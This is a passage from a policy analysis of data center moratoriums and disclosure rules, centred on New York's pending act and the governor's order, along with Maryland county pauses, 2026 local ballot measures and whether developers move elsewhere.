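Under the act, the environmental department could not approve a data center of 20 MW or more until at least three months after an in-person public hearing in a community where the developer wants to build. The developer would have to notify residents at least 30 days before the hearing. The notice has to state the project's exact location and explain in detail:

- the energy it is expected to use and the effects on the energy system
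- the water it is expected to use and the effects on wastewater
- the state and local financial incentives it has received or applied for

New York's act would require a developer to tell residents about its subsidies before it builds, through a notice in local print or digital publications. The notice would also have to include water figures, and the act has no exception that would let a developer leave them out as a trade secret. None of the laws in Utah, Oklahoma or South Dakota described earlier requires a developer to tell residents about its subsidies before building.

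The weakness is that the hearing only has to come before the state's approval, which may be well after the local vote. For example, the 80 MW project in the comparison of state reporting laws gets county approval on October 1, 2027, and breaks ground on June 1, 2028. If the developer gets its last state permit on the day construction starts, it could hold the hearing as late as March 1 and publish the notice as late as January 31. Residents would then get the figures four months after the county's vote. That is still at least seven months before Utah would have to put its water estimate online, and it leaves time to object to the state permit.

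A developer who applies for state and local permits at the same time might publish the notice before the local vote. Legislators could have guaranteed notice before the vote by making the hearing a condition of zoning approval, but that would have involved the state further in decisions that towns regard as their own.

The act also leaves out some things that residents have asked for elsewhere. It does not ban nondisclosure agreements or require the notice to name the company that will use the building. Operators would not have to publish their actual water use each year, so residents could not easily check the estimate. The state study would collect many of these figures, but the act does not require companies to supply them.

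The order has no comparable rule. Its community investment framework is meant to help towns negotiate for "transparency reporting", and the review of water rules may lead to new reporting requirements. For now, developers in New York can wait out the governor's pause without giving residents any figures.

*Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026), published in September, seems to contradict this. It says Hochul had announced "transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements" for data center developers and operators, but those rules almost certainly concern companies that develop AI models. The article's link refers to the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, and incident reporting is one of that law's main requirements. Campbell's long account of the governor's data center policy, published five weeks later,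 mentions no new disclosure rules for data centers.

### How much the threshold matters

The difference between 20 MW and 50 MW got a good deal of attention, but it does not affect the best-known projects. Press reports have named five planned data centers with these power demands:

| Location | Power demand |
|---|---|
| Massena | 635 MW |
| Lysander | 300 MW |
| Tonawanda | 300 MW |
| Ilion | 200 MW |
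| Albany | 180 MW |

Even the smallest is more than three times the order's threshold. Together they would draw 1,615 MW.

The order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests in the state grid operator's interconnection queue as of May 2026, according to DLA Piper. More than 8 GW of that joined the queue in 2025. The February bill had put the total at 9.5 GW. Developers will probably not build everything in the queue. Hochul has said that New York has 30 pending applications. If those are the same projects, they average about 400 MW each, which suggests that most of the demand comes from very large sites.

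Ten 40 MW data centers, all too small for the order to cover, would add only 400 MW to the queue, or about 3%. The lower threshold would therefore make little difference to the grid as a whole unless developers started designing projects to stay just under 50 MW. It would matter more to nearby towns. A 40 MW data center running at full power uses as much electricity as about 34,000 average households, and the order provides neither a pause on such a project nor a study of its effects on neighbors.

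It matters more whether the five named projects need a discretionary state permit. In readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), the environmental law group Earthjustice says that data centers, "even the largest ones", can sometimes avoid state permits, depending on where and how they are built. Earthjustice wants the state to consider requiring a permit for every new or expanding data center. The act would close part of this gap because its pause also covers registrations and other routine approvals. But it would not stop a project that needs no approval from the environmental department. The February bill would have stopped it, because that bill would also have paused local permits.

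### Industry and advocates

The tech industry prefers the order. Julie Samuels leads Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. She called the order "a pretty moderate position" and told Campbell that the group prefers Hochul's approach to the legislature's. In Maine and elsewhere, the industry had warned that a pause would make a state look "closed for business". Tech:NYC's position suggests that some of the largest companies can accept a pause of about a year if the alternative includes permanent rules on renewable power and costs.

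Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises developers, warned that the order "threatens to chill development in New York" and push investment elsewhere. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican who ran against Hochul in November, accused her of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world" and asked why she had not worked out a policy during her first four years. His question was fair, because the order begins a study that the state could have started without a pause, as Maryland did in 2025.

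Hochul answered that the scale of the pending projects had convinced her to "step back and let the state take control." The queue figures support her claim about the scale, but the argument for a pause depends on how many of those projects would have received their permits before a study was finished, and the figures don't show that.

A Siena University poll in August found that voters supported the order by two to one, Campbell reported, and in September 63% said they would not want a data center near their area after the pause ended. Hochul had made the pause a centerpiece of her campaign, but only 2% of likely voters in an October Quinnipiac poll named AI data centers as the most important issue in the race for governor.

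Environmental groups welcomed the order and have spent much of the time since criticizing the study. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that legislators and upstate residents still want the act in addition to the order.

### The study so far

In mid-September, two months after the order, the Public Service Commission published a draft scope, a plan listing what the study will examine. The commission filed it in an existing case on how large electricity users connect to the grid and gave the public 30 days to comment.

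On October 16, Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for 120 days for public comment and five public hearings. Krueger said that ordinary New Yorkers, if asked whether they knew they could comment, would "look at you like you have three heads", according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). The act sets its comment and hearing requirements for a draft of the finished study, not for the plan, although the legislators said their request was closer to what the act requires. Their concern was still reasonable, because any subject the commission leaves out of the final scope will not be studied.

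The commission extended the deadline by two weeks, to the day after the November election, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), an announcement from groups that rallied against the process. The draft scope lists water, air quality, noise, farmland, public health and several other subjects, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). The groups' complaint that the scope "only looks at the grid's ability to handle data centers" is therefore overstated.

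In November, 24 groups including Earthjustice made a more careful version of the same complaint. They argued that the study is built around changes to grid connection rules, so it could miss effects unrelated to grid connections. They also objected to the draft's definition of "no action", the baseline for comparison in an environmental study, as data centers continuing to expand without new safeguards. The groups want the state to compare this with a New York that has no new data centers.

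The choice of baseline can change the result a good deal. Suppose new data centers would use 10 million gallons of water a day under current rules and 7 million under stricter ones. The stricter rules would save 3 million gallons a day compared with the draft's baseline, but the state would still have to find 7 million more than if no new data centers were built. A study meant to inform the public should include both figures.

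New York City also asked for changes, in milder terms. It wanted the study to cover the full range of projects that might be built, their combined effects, and the risks to water supplies and grid reliability. The city has no obvious interest in prolonging the pause, so its criticism is harder to dismiss.

Earthjustice has an interest in a broader study because it would take longer, and the order ties the pause to the study. Developers benefit from a quick, narrow study.

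On October 28 the commission held a technical conference on how to supply large users with power. Presenters assumed that data centers would run on fossil fuels until 2035–2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice. If the presenters were right, the act's target of one-third renewable power by 2030 would be hard to meet, at least without contracts for power from elsewhere. Earthjustice has formally asked for a second conference, on renewable energy.

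The review was still under way on December 1, according to *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026). The commission still has to settle the scope, publish a draft study, take comments, hold a hearing and issue the final version with its findings. The staff's proposals on connecting large users are due on February 12, 2027. To finish everything by July 2027, as Hochul's one-year estimate implies, the agency would have to work quickly and face few disputes.

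Developers are using the time to win over their neighbors. TeraWulf, which plans a data center in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes region, scheduled an open house for December 1.

### Waiting for the governor's signature

The act was one of more than 750 bills the legislature passed in 2026, and in September it topped a list of those awaiting Hochul's decision, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). On December 2, Gonzalez and other supporters rallied to urge Hochul to sign the act. Nothing in the following days indicated that she had signed or vetoed it.

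In July, the law firm Hodgson Russ thought Governor Hochul would likely veto the act by the end of the year because she had already issued her own order (Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). A veto is still plausible, though she has since moved closer to parts of the act. In October she said that data centers must "bring their own power" or pay more for electricity, and that host communities should get millions of dollars in benefits. She did not commit to the hearings or the notice to residents.

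The act passed both chambers with more than the two-thirds of all members needed to override a veto, which is 42 senators and 100 assemblymembers. But to override one, members would have to return to Albany before the legislature's two-year term ends on December 31 and vote against a governor from the majority's own party. If she vetoes the act and they don't return, New York will keep its pause but lose the disclosure rule, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

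## What pauses had produced by December 2026

Nearly five months into New York's pause, the state had neither finished its study nor written a disclosure rule. States without a pause had meanwhile passed dozens of data center laws. Bernard counts 47 bills and resolutions enacted or adopted by the end of July 2026. Of these, 16 imposed new rules on data centers, nine cut back incentives, and 12 required data collection, a study or a report.

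The financial news service Debtwire found only 30 new laws, in 16 states, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026). Its count covers only 2026, up to June 14, while Bernard's runs six weeks longer and includes some laws from early 2025. Debtwire also treats matching House and Senate bills as one law, which reduced its total from 38 to 30. Most of that reduction came from Virginia, where it counted 15 bills as nine laws.

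None of Debtwire's 30 laws came from a state with a pause in force, because no state had one until New York's order, a month after Debtwire's count. Bernard's count ends two weeks after the order, too soon for the order to have produced any of the 47.

Proposing a pause seems to have made little difference to whether a state passed a data center law. Debtwire counted 16 states that passed one, and five of them had considered a pause: Maine, Maryland, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. That is 29% of the 17 states with pause proposals, compared with 33% (11) of the other 33 states. The comparison is crude, since some legislatures did not meet in 2026 and some laws matter much more than others, but it doesn't support the idea that a state has to debate a pause before it will regulate.

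Virginia is probably the best example. A House committee put off its pause bill until 2027, and the legislature then passed two laws that require the kind of information the pauses were meant to allow time to gather. One requires a site assessment covering noise, water and environmental effects when a developer seeks rezoning for a facility of 100 MW or more. The other requires reports on how much drinking water and reclaimed water data centers with air permits receive each month. The site assessment comes before the local vote, earlier than the water figures in Utah or South Dakota.

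Supporters of a pause can fairly answer that Virginia wrote these rules late. The state already had hundreds of data centers, and developers could keep applying while the legislature worked on the rules.

### Other states after New York's order

In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that governors and legislators elsewhere were "iffy" about following New York. By early December there was no sign that another state had stopped issuing permits.

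Texas came closest to a pause, with an audit that has held up grid connections since August. Such a halt can be a good way for a state to collect information, but the public has learned little from this one because almost no developers have agreed to let their information be published.

Instead of a pause, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, released standards in May that tie state support, faster permits and sales tax exemptions to requirements on energy costs, transparency, jobs and the environment. In August he added the ban on nondisclosure agreements at his own agencies. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed regulations in September but no pause, according to *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026). New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, announced a plan in May to have data centers report their energy and water use twice a year.

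Three states paused tax breaks instead of construction. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker first proposed a pause to the legislature, then declared one himself in June, to run for two years from July 1. Arizona's budget stopped data center tax credits for three years. Ohio Governor Mike DeWine told the state's tax credit authority to stop taking new exemption requests until legislators had finished a study. Like construction pauses, these give a state time, in this case to find out what it would get in return before it commits to giving up decades of tax revenue. Developers who don't need the tax break can keep building.

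ION Analytics also lists Vermont with Maine as a state where the legislature passed a pause and the governor vetoed it. The Vermont bill was HB 727, not the S.205 described earlier. Governor Phil Scott thought the state already had suitable regulations and didn't need the bill, and the legislature failed to override his veto. Bernard mentions only Maine's veto, so HB 727 may have been closer to a set of rules than to a pause like Maine's.

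One pause bill, the Virginia bill that the committee put off, carries over to a 2027 session. Texas legislators will take up Abbott's proposals, including annual reports from data centers, in 2027. In most other states, sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills.

### What local pauses led to

Cities and counties moved much faster. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, a Brookings Institution article (Turner Lee and West, 2026), reports that at least 100 localities had paused data centers by the summer. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites the news site Heatmap's count of more than 530 local laws, which also includes bans and other restrictions.

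Frederick County, Maryland, has paused data centers twice. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater ordered the first pause in June 2025 to stop developers from getting in ahead of stronger rules. In a statement from Frederick County (2025), she said council members and residents were worried about developers "rushing data center applications into the process." Officials had already largely designed the new rule, and Fitzwater and the council had announced a bill to confine data centers to an area around a former industrial site near Adamstown.

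Frederick County's pause did lead to a rule. In December 2025, the council created a special zone of about 2,600 acres for data centers. Many residents thought that was far too much. They needed 15,611 valid signatures to force a referendum and collected 21,029, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Maryland's Supreme Court then kept the question off the ballot (Key, *Maryland Supreme Court Upholds Decision Blocking Frederick County Data Center Referendum*, June 30, 2026).

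Fitzwater ordered the second pause the next day. It stops the county from accepting or processing applications for new data centers and substations until December 31, 2026, while officials wait for the state's study of data centers, according to *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development* (Gibson, 2026). The study was due on September 1, which would leave the county four months to use it before the pause ends. Projects can continue if they are under construction or on land for which the county had approved a letter about public facilities before June 17, 2025, MeriTalk SLG reported. By the time of the second pause, the county had spent three and a half years on workgroups, hearings and community meetings about data centers.

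Frederick also has a disclosure rule, issued as a second order, that requires developers to register their projected energy use with the state's utility commission and prove it to the county before their applications can advance. Fitzwater issued this order together with the pause, so she did not need the pause to write it. The rule may be of limited use to residents because Maryland's new energy law lets the public see only combined, anonymous figures for large customers.

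The county also restarted talks on a community benefit agreement for the Quantum Frederick campus, which had already brought in more than $50 million in recordation tax, a charge on registering property documents. In September, Fitzwater rejected an agreement that another developer, Catellus, had proposed for a campus in Adamstown, according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026).

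Other Maryland counties have mostly made their pauses longer:

| County | First step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Frederick | Pause from June 2025 | Data center zone in December 2025; second pause to December 31, 2026 |
| Prince George's | Pause from September to December 2025 | Two-year pause |
| Montgomery | Six-month pause from June 2026 | 18-month pause |
| Baltimore County | Pause by July 2026 | One-year extension in September |
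| Anne Arundel | 15-month pause in September 2026 | Still running |
| Harford | Permanent ban by September 2026 | — |

A task force had been studying data centers in Prince George's County for five months when the county executive, Aisha Braveboy, ordered a pause. She wanted to give agencies time to make "informed data center permitting decisions", according to The BayNet's *Prince George’s County Pauses Data Center Development Amid Growing Debate* (2025). The pause was due to end in December 2025. By July 2026 the county had adopted a two-year pause, according to the law firm Venable's briefing *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026).

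Montgomery County Executive Marc Elrich said his six-month order was meant to "create time" to set clear rules before any applications moved forward, according to WTOP's *Montgomery County rolls out a 6-month moratorium on permits for data centers* (2026). Council members then settled on 18 months, after one had proposed six months and two others had wanted two years, States Newsroom reported. The council's bill also included a cap on the size of data centers, which is at least the beginning of a permanent rule.

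Baltimore County's council voted on September 22 to extend its pause (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). A day earlier, Anne Arundel's council had unanimously chosen a pause over an outright ban and exempted expansions of existing sites (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). Harford banned data centers permanently after residents organized against a proposed campus on a golf course, and it is the only Maryland county with a permanent ban (Bansil, 2026, *How 2 political outsiders led the push*).

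A council may extend a pause because officials are taking the study seriously, or because ending the pause is unpopular and the council would have to defend whatever gets built next. It is hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies unless the council publishes what it has learned so far.

Hill County, Texas, dropped its pause after two weeks and adopted a development checklist. A developer that had sued for $100 million settled for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale. The county wrote the checklist very quickly, probably more because of the lawsuit than the pause.

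A company that wants to build California's largest data center has challenged Imperial County's pause in court. California counties can adopt an emergency pause only against a "current and immediate threat" to health, safety or welfare, and the developer argues that local opposition doesn't meet that test. At a hearing in July, the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm justified its pause. A county that wants an emergency pause to study the effects of data centers therefore needs some evidence of those effects first.

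WilmerHale advises developers that the rules a place adopts during a pause may matter more than the pause itself. Those rules usually cover where data centers can go, how far they must be from homes, how loud they can be and what water they can use. They only sometimes require disclosure. In Groton, Connecticut, a one-year pause ended in a ban on all but small data centers, which left little for a disclosure rule to cover.

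Many towns in Pennsylvania can't use a pause because the state's Supreme Court ruled against such pauses in 2001. A state House bill of June 24 would let municipalities pause data centers while they rewrite their land-use rules. Without that power, a township that starts writing stricter rules gives developers a reason to apply before it finishes. Frederick's first pause prevented that kind of rush. There is no sign that the bill has become law.

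### Ballot measures

Some residents sought a ban before officials had finished their studies. In Ohio, a campaign proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW statewide. The attorney general approved its petition on March 26, and the campaign had until July 1 to collect 413,487 valid signatures. The amendment evidently did not make the ballot, because November's results include only local measures in Ohio.

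On November 3, voters in the Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above the same 25 MW threshold, and five other Ohio communities approved outright bans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted 41 local measures across the country, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters favored restricting data centers in all but one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

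Earlier reports gave lower totals because counting was still under way. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) counted 33 restrictions passed or leading on election night, with about a dozen results to come. According to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and 77% of voters rejected data center development. Several measures in Illinois and one in New Jersey were only advisory, so Mahoney overstates their effect in writing that every measure outside Harwood either banned data centers or halted all planned ones.

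The 77% figure can't be applied to the whole country because these places had chosen to vote on data centers, usually after one had been proposed or seemed likely to be. In NBC's national exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters can consider many issues major factors, which helps explain why that share was so much higher than the 2% in New York who named AI data centers as the single most important issue in the governor's race.

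Few of the winning measures had much to do with study or disclosure. A town that has banned data centers doesn't need to know how much water one would use. Under its measure, Janesville, Wisconsin, must now get voters' approval before it sells, leases or approves the development of a former General Motors site for a project costing more than $450 million. Trapnell described the measure as covering any development of that cost, but Ballotpedia lists it as applying only to that site. Although it contains no disclosure rule, the measure may do more for transparency, because a company that has to win an election will find it difficult to keep its name, water use or tax breaks secret.

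A petition for a direct vote can also remove rules. Residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned for a referendum on the city's data center ordinance because they thought it was too weak. In March the council repealed the ordinance 4–2 instead of holding the vote, which left the city without one until the council passed a replacement. The mayor said that waiting for a vote would have suspended the ordinance for five months and left the city unable to act, while repeal let the council pass a new one at any time.

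### Making use of a pause

Turner Lee and West argue that pauses are no substitute for oversight, and they want governments to combine a pause with data gathering, transparency and collaboration. Prince George's County's record fits their argument fairly well, because extending a halt doesn't change what developers must do when it ends. But a pause does prevent approvals under the old rules, which later oversight can't undo. If a county approves a campus in the month before its new rules take effect, the developer may have a right to build under the old ones.

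The Georgetown Climate Center calls pauses "a blunt policy instrument". It sorts them into three types by their goals and features to help officials identify the concerns they are trying to address. It also suggests that states and companies could address some of those concerns before anyone proposes a pause by being more transparent, consulting residents, saving resources, and cutting emissions. A company that published its water estimate with its first application would remove one common reason for a pause, but it wouldn't satisfy people who oppose any data center nearby.

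The most practical advice comes from Dean Jackson and Tim Bernard, writing for Tech Policy Press. They drew on 17 public guides, proposed state laws and local plans to list what officials could do during a pause. On disclosure, they suggest that a town:

- ban nondisclosure agreements
- require the names of all the companies involved, including the one that will use the site
- require figures for water and energy use and treat them as public records, not trade secrets
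- require reports on noise, jobs, wages and tax breaks

They also recommend ending "by-right" zoning, under which a data center that meets the existing rules needs no vote by elected officials and no public hearing. A hearing would also help with disclosure by giving residents a chance to ask questions. A town could also require a letter from the utility confirming that it has enough capacity. For enforcement, they prefer penalties that increase with each violation, up to withdrawing a site's permits, because a small fine is unlikely to deter a company worth billions. Utah's maximum fine for missing water reports, for example, is $100 a day.

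Their list weakens the case for a long pause. A town that can copy a tested disclosure rule from a guide needs time only for legal drafting, a hearing and a vote, and perhaps for an engineer to check the local water supply, which might take a few months in all. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends at least 180 days, so that residents have time to hear about the proposals and take part.

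Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch disagrees. In The Real News Network's *In a divided country, U.S. residents agree on one thing*, he says the stronger pauses last longer and require detailed studies, and that hurrying the studies would lead to the wrong policy. He has a point about some questions, since nobody can tell from a guide how ten data centers would affect one aquifer. But a government could pass a rule in the first months of a pause that makes developers publish their expected water use, without waiting for that answer. The figures would help the people doing the study, and the government could use them to write the remaining rules.

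### Whether projects move elsewhere

The industry warns that a pause drives developers away. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* relies on much the same prediction to argue that local pauses are too small.

There is little evidence on whether pauses push data center projects into other states. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, Tennessee. This shows that developers can move in response to opposition, but the institute describes "pushback" in Memphis rather than a pause. One project also can't show how often developers move, or whether a pause is more likely to make them move than protests or a power shortage.

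Tracking individual projects is also difficult, because developers often look at several towns before choosing one. If a company drops a site in a county with a pause and builds in the next county, it may have preferred the second site all along. Some canceled projects never move. The project in Jay, Maine, lost its operator after the governor vetoed the pause, and the site's owner later applied again in the same place.

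A better test would compare applications on both sides of a state border before and after a pause, such as New York's. If developers are leaving because of New York's order, applications for data centers of 50 MW or more should rise faster in northern Pennsylvania than in the rest of that state, while smaller projects, which the order doesn't cover, should show no such difference. This comparison would help separate the order's effect from the growth in demand everywhere. However, Pennsylvania's offers of faster permits could also draw some projects across the border, and a few months of applications probably wouldn't be enough to tell.
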